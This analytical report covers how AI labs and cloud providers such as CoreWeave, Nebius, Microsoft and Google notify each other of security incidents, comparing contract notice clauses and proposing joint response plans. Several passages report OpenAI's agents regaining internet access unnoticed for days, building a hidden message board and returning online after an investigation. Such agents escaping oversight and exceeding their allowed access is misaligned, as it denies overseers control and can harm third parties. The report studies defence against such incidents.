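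People who know the old council, CIPAC, well disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI restores its legal protections. Smart Cities Dive reports that the new body lacks CIPAC's "liability protections", and quotes officials at the health and water ISACs who are worried by this. The FDD brief says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. A former DHS official had told reporters in January that CIPAC shielded companies when they spoke to many organisations at once, whereas the 2015 Act covered only one-to-one conversations with the government (CyberScoop's *Sources*).

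The disagreement seems to come from using "liability protection" to mean both an exemption from public-meeting rules and protection from lawsuits. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official explains that CIPAC's special status was an exemption from the law on federal advisory committees, which requires public notice of meetings and public records. The notice that created ANCHOR-CI, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, states that it has the same exemption. The exemption never stopped anyone from requesting documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and closing a meeting to the public does not by itself protect the participants from lawsuits.

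The former CISA official's account is more convincing, because Congress never wrote CIPAC into law and a department can't normally grant companies immunity from lawsuits by publishing a notice. The January claim about the 2015 Act also looks too narrow. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes the Act as letting companies share among themselves as well as with the government. The ISAC officials' worry still matters in practice, because companies that believe they have lost a protection will say less in meetings, whether or not the protection ever existed. DHS could help by publishing a plain statement of what the exemption covers.

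ANCHOR-CI could be more useful to AI companies than CIPAC was. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that cloud providers and data-centre operators never fit neatly into the old system of sectors. The new system allows councils for industries that serve several sectors, and others for threats that affect more than one. A council for AI computing could include labs, hyperscalers, neoclouds and inference providers.

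However, CISA's director approves every member, whereas industries used to choose their own. That could bring in neoclouds that the labs might not have invited, but it could also make companies wary of annoying the agency that decides whether they can stay. These councils advise the government and make plans, so a neocloud that finds an intruder overnight still needs an ISAC, or the phone number of the lab whose machines the intruder has reached.

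## Contracts and joint response plans between labs and clouds

If an intruder copies a lab's model weights from a neocloud and takes no personal data, the law mostly doesn't require the neocloud to tell the lab, though their contract might. Most of these contracts are secret, but cloud companies publish their standard terms, and CoreWeave has filed its OpenAI and Meta contracts with the US securities regulator.

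A contract can require a lab or its cloud provider to warn the other about an incident. The companies also need to agree in advance on a joint response plan, so that they can reach the right engineer in the middle of the night and the logs they need haven't been deleted.

### What six contracts promise

Microsoft's data-protection addendum (2025) and Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* contain the standard terms of two hyperscalers. CoreWeave's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) and Nebius' *Data Processing Agreement* contain those of two neoclouds. The two negotiated contracts are CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreements* with OpenAI, which both chief executives signed in May 2025, and with Meta, filed the same year.

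| Contract | What triggers notice | Time limit | Data that counts | Subcontractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, standard | A breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys data while Microsoft is processing it | Promptly and without undue delay | Everything the customer supplies, including software | Microsoft answers for them, and gives six months' notice before a new one can reach customer data |
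| Google Cloud, standard | A breach of Google's own security with the same effects | Promptly and without undue delay | All customer data | Google is fully liable for them, and gives 30 days' notice of new ones |
| CoreWeave, standard | A compromise of the data or its safeguards that counts as a breach under data-protection law | Without undue delay | Personal data only | CoreWeave answers for them, and gives 30 days' notice |
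| Nebius, standard | A breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys the data | Without undue delay | Personal data only | Nebius answers for them, and gives 15 days' notice |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Loss of, or unauthorised access to, OpenAI's confidential information, or an intrusion at a subcontractor's site linked to it | Without undue delay; any fixed limit is redacted | Confidential information | OpenAI must approve those that do core work; CoreWeave is liable for them |
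| CoreWeave with Meta | Unauthorised or accidental loss, use or disclosure of confidential information, or access to it | Immediately; the outer limit is redacted | Confidential information, including everything Meta stores | Meta must approve them, and they must accept CoreWeave's obligations |

The terms differ most in three situations a lab might face. In each, the lab stores model weights but no personal data, and the provider has discovered the intrusion. The table gives the most natural reading of each notice clause, though a court could disagree.

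| What happened | Microsoft | Google | CoreWeave and Nebius, standard | CoreWeave with OpenAI | CoreWeave with Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder used a flaw in the provider's systems to copy the weights | Notice due | Notice due | Not due | Notice due | Notice due |
| A thief copied the weights with a key that the lab had leaked | Unclear | Probably not due | Not due | Due, unless the leak broke OpenAI's own security duties | Notice due |
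| An intruder entered a subcontractor's data centre, with no sign of access to the lab's data | Not due | Not due | Not due | Notice due | Probably not due |

The neoclouds' standard terms do not entitle a lab to be told if its weights are stolen, because the terms follow data-protection law and weights are not personal data. Another part of the contract may add a broader duty to notify, so a lab should check before it signs.

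The leaked key is the hardest case for these contracts. Google promises notice of a breach of "Google's security", which has not failed when its systems admit someone with a valid key. Microsoft's wording is broader, but its *GDPR Breach Notification* says the company doesn't monitor or respond to incidents in the customer's area of responsibility. A provider that noticed the theft would very likely tell the lab anyway, but the lab would be relying on the provider's goodwill.

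None of the standard terms sets a limit in hours. Microsoft separately promises Azure customers notice within 72 hours of when it "declared a breach", unless it believes the notice would increase the risk to other customers. That exception is reasonable when a warning would reveal an unrepaired flaw. Starting the 72 hours at the declaration is a bigger weakness, because a customer can't see when Microsoft declares a breach or how long it investigated first.

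These notice clauses also don't cover a serious flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. SemiAnalysis found that one tenant at a neocloud could run commands on another's machines. The other tenants would probably have had no right to be told about this under any of the six clauses.

Microsoft and Google specify in their contracts, as CoreWeave does in its contract with OpenAI, that sending a notice is not in itself an admission of fault, which removes one reason to stay silent.

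### What OpenAI and Meta negotiated

CoreWeave's standard terms and its two large contracts offer a rare comparison of what customers with different bargaining power get from the same supplier. CoreWeave promises ordinary customers notice of incidents affecting personal data, whereas it must notify OpenAI of incidents affecting any of OpenAI's confidential information. It must also preserve the evidence, cooperate fully with the investigation and work out with OpenAI how to prevent a repeat. At least two leading AI developers have thus won a good deal of transparency from an infrastructure provider, so Atlantic Council was too pessimistic in holding that they can't demand it. The contracts don't show, however, how well CoreWeave keeps its promises.

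The contract also requires OpenAI to tell CoreWeave within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that affects CoreWeave's systems or confidential information. CoreWeave pays OpenAI's costs of helping to investigate, unless OpenAI's own security failure caused the incident. This term is sensible because a lab has less reason to withhold a report if it won't have to pay for that work. The filed copy redacts whatever deadline applies to CoreWeave.

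Neither contract does much to help third parties. The agreement with OpenAI recognises OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, but most of the results become CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI found a flaw that also exposed Meta, it would have to give CoreWeave the results and couldn't warn Meta without CoreWeave's permission.

Meta's contract goes further by barring CoreWeave from telling any third party about a security incident without Meta's written approval, unless data-protection law requires it. Suppose an intruder uses one technician's account to read both Meta's and OpenAI's storage. CoreWeave would owe OpenAI prompt written notice, but Meta could veto statements about the incident. CoreWeave's lawyers would probably treat this as two incidents and tell each customer only about its own data. OpenAI might then never learn what investigators found on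 Meta's machines, such as a program the intruder left there.

Meta has a fair reason to want this control, because a supplier that talks too early may get the facts wrong or reveal what Meta was working on. The control would protect Meta almost as well with a narrow exception that let CoreWeave give other affected customers the intruder's network addresses, methods and hours of activity, as long as it left out Meta's name and data.

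### The arithmetic of notice

Notification delays can add up when news of a breach passes through several companies. Suppose a neocloud tells a hyperscaler about a breach, the hyperscaler tells an inference provider, and the inference provider tells a bank. If each of the three is allowed to wait 72 hours before telling the next company, the bank might not hear for nine days. If each is allowed to wait 24 hours, the bank might not hear for three days.

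This is the longest delay the contracts permit, and companies can be quicker. If a contract says only "without undue delay", it sets no *T*, so the longest permitted delay can't be calculated.

In October 2026, thieves began using one stolen key heavily four days after they first tested it, so a three-day wait would have helped its owner but a nine-day wait would not have.

The wait can be longer than *n × T* because a company's clock may start only once it has decided that an incident counts as a breach. If each of the three companies takes a day to decide and then uses its full 72 hours, the bank waits 12 days. Much of that extra time is unnecessary. The neocloud has to investigate before it knows what happened, but the companies after it could forward the warning within an hour and investigate afterwards.

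The neocloud could also tell all the affected companies at once. Everyone would then hear within *T* hours, regardless of the number of steps.

None of this counts the time before anyone recognises the incident. If that takes *R* hours, the last company in the chain may not hear until *R + n × T* hours after the intrusion began. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been able to reach the internet again for about eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The next table uses that figure for *R* in the invented chain of three notices.

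| Arrangement | Days to recognise | Days to notify | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps of 72 hours | 11.5 | 9 | 20.5 |
| Three steps of 24 hours | 11.5 | 3 | 14.5 |
| Direct notice to everyone within 24 hours | 11.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Three steps of 72 hours, recognised in half the time | 5.75 | 9 | 14.75 |
| Direct notice within 24 hours, recognised in half the time | 5.75 | 1 | 6.75 |

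Halving the time it takes to recognise the incident helps the bank about as much as cutting every deadline from 72 hours to 24. Once direct notice is in place, almost all the remaining delay is the time taken to recognise the incident, and a stricter deadline can save a day at most.

The delay may have been longer than eleven and a half days. OpenAI's agents built a message board that Nanos and colleagues trace back to 12 May, nearly ten weeks before that alert. The notice period under any notice clause would not have started until somebody recognised the incident.

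Contracts can shorten *R* only indirectly. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to monitor its own systems for suspicious activity, including attempted break-ins, which should help. A lab could also ask for the right to hear about unexplained activity on its account before anyone has called it an incident, since the lab may immediately recognise activity that the provider can't explain.

### Reaching customers the provider can't see

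Direct notice works only if the company that finds the intruder knows whom to call. A neocloud knows its own tenants but not its tenants' customers, and the standard terms don't require it to find out. Microsoft makes its customers solely responsible for any notices they owe to others. Google requires a customer that handles personal data on someone else's behalf to forward Google's notice promptly, so the warning still goes through the customer instead of directly from Google.

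Companies have good commercial reasons to keep customer lists from their suppliers. For example, Nebius rents out GPUs and also sells inference through its Token Factory service, so an inference provider that rented GPUs from Nebius and shared its customer list would be giving sales leads to a competitor. Under the terms of the contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI, even the contract's existence is confidential, although a filing has since made the contract public.

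To get around this, an independent organisation, perhaps an ISAC, could hold the emergency contacts. The inference provider would register its customers there under a code. In an emergency, the neocloud would send one message to that code, and the organisation would forward it to everyone registered, so the neocloud would never see their names. The neocloud could use the message to tell customers that an intruder had reached certain machines and that they should replace their keys, but not to tell each customer what the intruder had taken from them.

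The inference provider might dislike this, because some customers would disconnect before it knew whether they were in danger. A head start of perhaps two hours would let it prepare an explanation. This is a suggestion, not an established practice. The organisation would also have to protect a list that many attackers would want.

A simpler measure is to write the first notice so that any recipient can forward it. It would leave out the names of other tenants and carry a label that permits sharing down the chain. The inference provider could then forward it within minutes, without asking its lawyers to rewrite it.

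Labs can also find out in advance how long their chains of subcontractors are. Microsoft must give customers six months' notice before it lets a new subcontractor access their data, and it must let them cancel the affected service. A lab might learn this way that Microsoft planned to run the lab's work on a neocloud's machines, but only if the neocloud counted as a company that processes the data, so the lab would do better to ask directly.

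### What the response guides add

NIST, the US standards agency, revised its general guidance on incident response in April 2025. The guidance recommends that organizations include suppliers in planning, response and recovery, and that contracts state how the parties will share information and who may act on whose behalf.

CISA published its AI collaboration playbook in January 2025, after two exercises in 2024 with companies and other governments. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should include when it voluntarily reports an AI security incident to CISA, and explains what CISA may do with the report. It is mainly about sharing with the government and its partners, so it doesn't explain how a neocloud should warn a lab.

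The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include labs and large cloud providers, has a framework that adapts incident response to AI systems. The framework recommends recording information that ordinary security logs often lack, such as the prompts a model received, the tools an agent used and what the agent stored in its memory.

All three rest mostly on the judgement of experienced people. Nobody has compared companies that follow them with companies that don't. The incidents of 2023 to 2026 provide some independent support for particular steps and much less for others.

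### Contacts and credentials

If a neocloud's staff notice someone using a technician's account to read a lab's storage at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the joint response plan should first give them the phone number of someone at the lab who is awake and has the authority to act. The lab needs a similar number at the neocloud.

Microsoft's and Google's standard terms require the customer to keep its contact details current, and notice normally goes by email. CoreWeave's notices to OpenAI go to the account holder's email address, with a copy to another address that is redacted in the filing. Email is fine for keeping a record of notices but risky for urgent warnings. In 2023, the people who had broken into Microsoft's email service were reading their victims' mail, so they might have read the warnings too. Some victims also mistook Microsoft's genuine alerts for spam. A lab and its cloud provider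 should therefore agree on a separate channel, such as a phone line or a messaging service that doesn't use either company's normal logins, and on a way to verify a caller's identity.

The night staff then need to know which credentials to revoke. Each company should keep a record of every credential it has given the other, including what it gives access to, who is responsible for it and how to revoke it. The record should identify the credentials without containing them, so that someone who steals it can't use them. Both companies should store a copy somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems it describes.

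The Fireworks breaches strongly support this step, since Cursor deactivated its exposed key only after finding the intruder on its own. A record of keys wouldn't have alerted Cursor to the intruder, but a customer with such a record can act on even a vague warning by cancelling every key the supplier holds.

### Logs and evidence

The lab will next want to know what the intruder read. The plan should list which logs the neocloud keeps, how long it keeps them, and how quickly the lab can get the entries about its own account. The case for this is strong. The Commerce Department couldn't reconstruct the 2023 intrusion because Microsoft had never collected the logs it needed. The right retention period is less clear. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended six months for logs of access to customers' data, but that is a judgement, and some intruders stay longer.

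OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to preserve records after an incident, but this only helps with records that CoreWeave still has. The same contract commits CoreWeave to a "zero retention policy" for the data that OpenAI stores. A lab has good reason to want its data deleted, but an engineer who reads a deletion rule too broadly could delete the access logs too. The joint response plan should therefore list the logs that must be kept.

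Protecting other tenants' confidentiality slows the sharing of incident information. For example, a technician's account at a neocloud may have opened forty tenants' storage, and a lab that is one of those tenants has no right to see what happened to the other thirty-nine. If the neocloud labels log entries by tenant as it records them, it can pull out one lab's entries in minutes. Otherwise, someone has to sort them during the emergency. When an incident affects several tenants, an outside forensic company could examine everything and tell each tenant only what concerns it.

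The companies should also copy the affected machines before anyone repairs them. Cloud machines are often temporary, and restarting one can destroy the contents of its memory. In the 2023 investigation, a copy of a rented server's disk led the State Department to another compromised account. The plan should specify who makes the copy, where it goes, and how both sides can later prove that nobody changed it. When the intruder is an AI agent, the lab should also preserve the agent's prompts and written reasoning, because the neocloud will usually have no copy of them.

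### Who may shut what down

If the technician's account belongs to the neocloud, the neocloud can simply disable it. Deciding what to do is much harder when the danger comes from the tenant's own machines, for example if a lab's agents are using them to attack another company.

CoreWeave's two large contracts, with Meta and OpenAI, differ on whether it may suspend service for security reasons. It may suspend Meta's service at its "sole discretion" to protect the security of its network or hardware. It may suspend OpenAI's service only in a few circumstances, such as a court order, a regulator's binding demand, an agreed outage, an event outside its control, unpaid bills, or a request from OpenAI. A security emergency isn't one of them. If OpenAI used the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave could ask OpenAI to cover claims from third parties, but it couldn't end the contract for that reason.

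OpenAI's position is understandable, because an interruption in the middle of a training run can be very expensive, and a supplier free to interrupt service could threaten to do so in a dispute over money. But read literally, the contract would make CoreWeave wait for OpenAI to respond even while OpenAI's agents were breaking into someone else's systems.

A compromise would let the provider block a machine's external connections for an hour or two if nobody at the lab answers the emergency number. The machine would stay on, which preserves the evidence in its memory and may allow some of the work to continue. The lab could lift the block as soon as a named person took responsibility, and the provider would owe compensation if it had acted without reasonable grounds.

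A lab should also decide beforehand which connections to its supplier it can cut without stopping its work. Notion and Uber could both disconnect from Fireworks within a day, but a lab that trains a model on a neocloud's machines can't leave so easily. Most labs could probably cancel the supplier's remote access to their systems first and keep the GPUs running.

The Fireworks cases support quick disconnection by customers, but no comparable case has tested a provider's power to isolate a lab. That power is only a recommendation, although it fits NIST's advice to settle in advance who may act for whom.

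### Tools, rehearsals and review

Before an incident, the companies should agree on which tools they may use to examine the evidence. These should include at least one AI model that they can run themselves, as Hugging Face had to do in July 2026. The plan should also name the hosted models that each side may use. Otherwise, the neocloud's staff might paste the lab's logs into a model run by the lab's main competitor. One well-documented case supports this step, and preparing for it takes little work.

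The evidence for rehearsals is weaker. NIST recommends exercises that include suppliers, and CISA used its two exercises to write the playbook, which suggests that exercises help people find gaps in a plan. No published case shows that a lab and a cloud provider handled a real break-in better because they had practised together.

Every few months, someone at the neocloud could call the lab's emergency number at night, without warning, and ask the lab to cancel a harmless test key. This rehearsal takes little effort, and the time from the call to the cancellation is a better guide to how fast the two companies can respond than any deadline in their contract. The lab could test the neocloud in the same way.

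After a real incident, the companies should combine their timelines. The July attack is good evidence that a shared review gives a more accurate history, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each needed the other's records. It is less certain that a shared review prevents the next incident, since OpenAI had investigated its agents' activity in early July and the agents were back online within days.

Lawyers may resist a shared review, because a frank account of mistakes could help whichever side later sues. The companies could record the agreed facts and repairs in one document and settle who pays in another. They should also agree in advance on what they may share with other providers, because otherwise the most useful lessons will stay confidential between the two companies.

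### False alarms and small customers

A provider that warns tenants about every suspicion will waste a lot of their time. Suppose that a neocloud with 40 tenants investigates 20 suspicious events a month, of which one is real, and that each warning takes a tenant three hours to check. Warning everyone about every event would take up 2,400 hours of the tenants' time a month, and they would soon stop reading the messages. If each event touched two tenants' machines on average, and the neocloud warned only those two, the total would fall to 120 hours. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that sending warnings only to the right companies saves more time than waiting to be certain.

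The response should also depend on how much harm it would do if the lab turned out to be wrong. A lab can replace a key on suspicion alone, but it should have better evidence before it stops a training run.

Small customers have the most trouble negotiating security terms and joint response plans. A start-up that rents a few servers has to accept the provider's standard contract. The shortage of AI chips makes this worse because, as the Atlantic Council points out, companies may put fast access to computing ahead of security. A small company also can't staff an emergency phone line overnight.

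A small customer still has a few options. CoreWeave's standard terms let a customer send written questions about security once a year. The customer could ask who would notify it of an intrusion, how soon, and whether the theft of a model counts as one. Nebius allows an annual inspection by an independent auditor but may charge the customer for its costs, so few small customers will use it. Nanos and colleagues offer a free program that checks a rented machine for outdated software with known flaws. The program can examine only what a tenant can see, and it can't tell whether anyone has already broken in.

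Large customers could do more to improve small customers' contracts than the small customers could themselves. Once CoreWeave has the staff and systems to warn OpenAI about stolen files that contain no personal data, extending the same promise to other tenants should cost it fairly little. Labs could ask for this when they renew their contracts. They would benefit too, because an intruder who goes unnoticed in a start-up's account may reach the lab's next. CoreWeave, OpenAI and Meta could also agree to publish the time limits redacted from the filings, so that smaller customers would at least know what limit to ask for.
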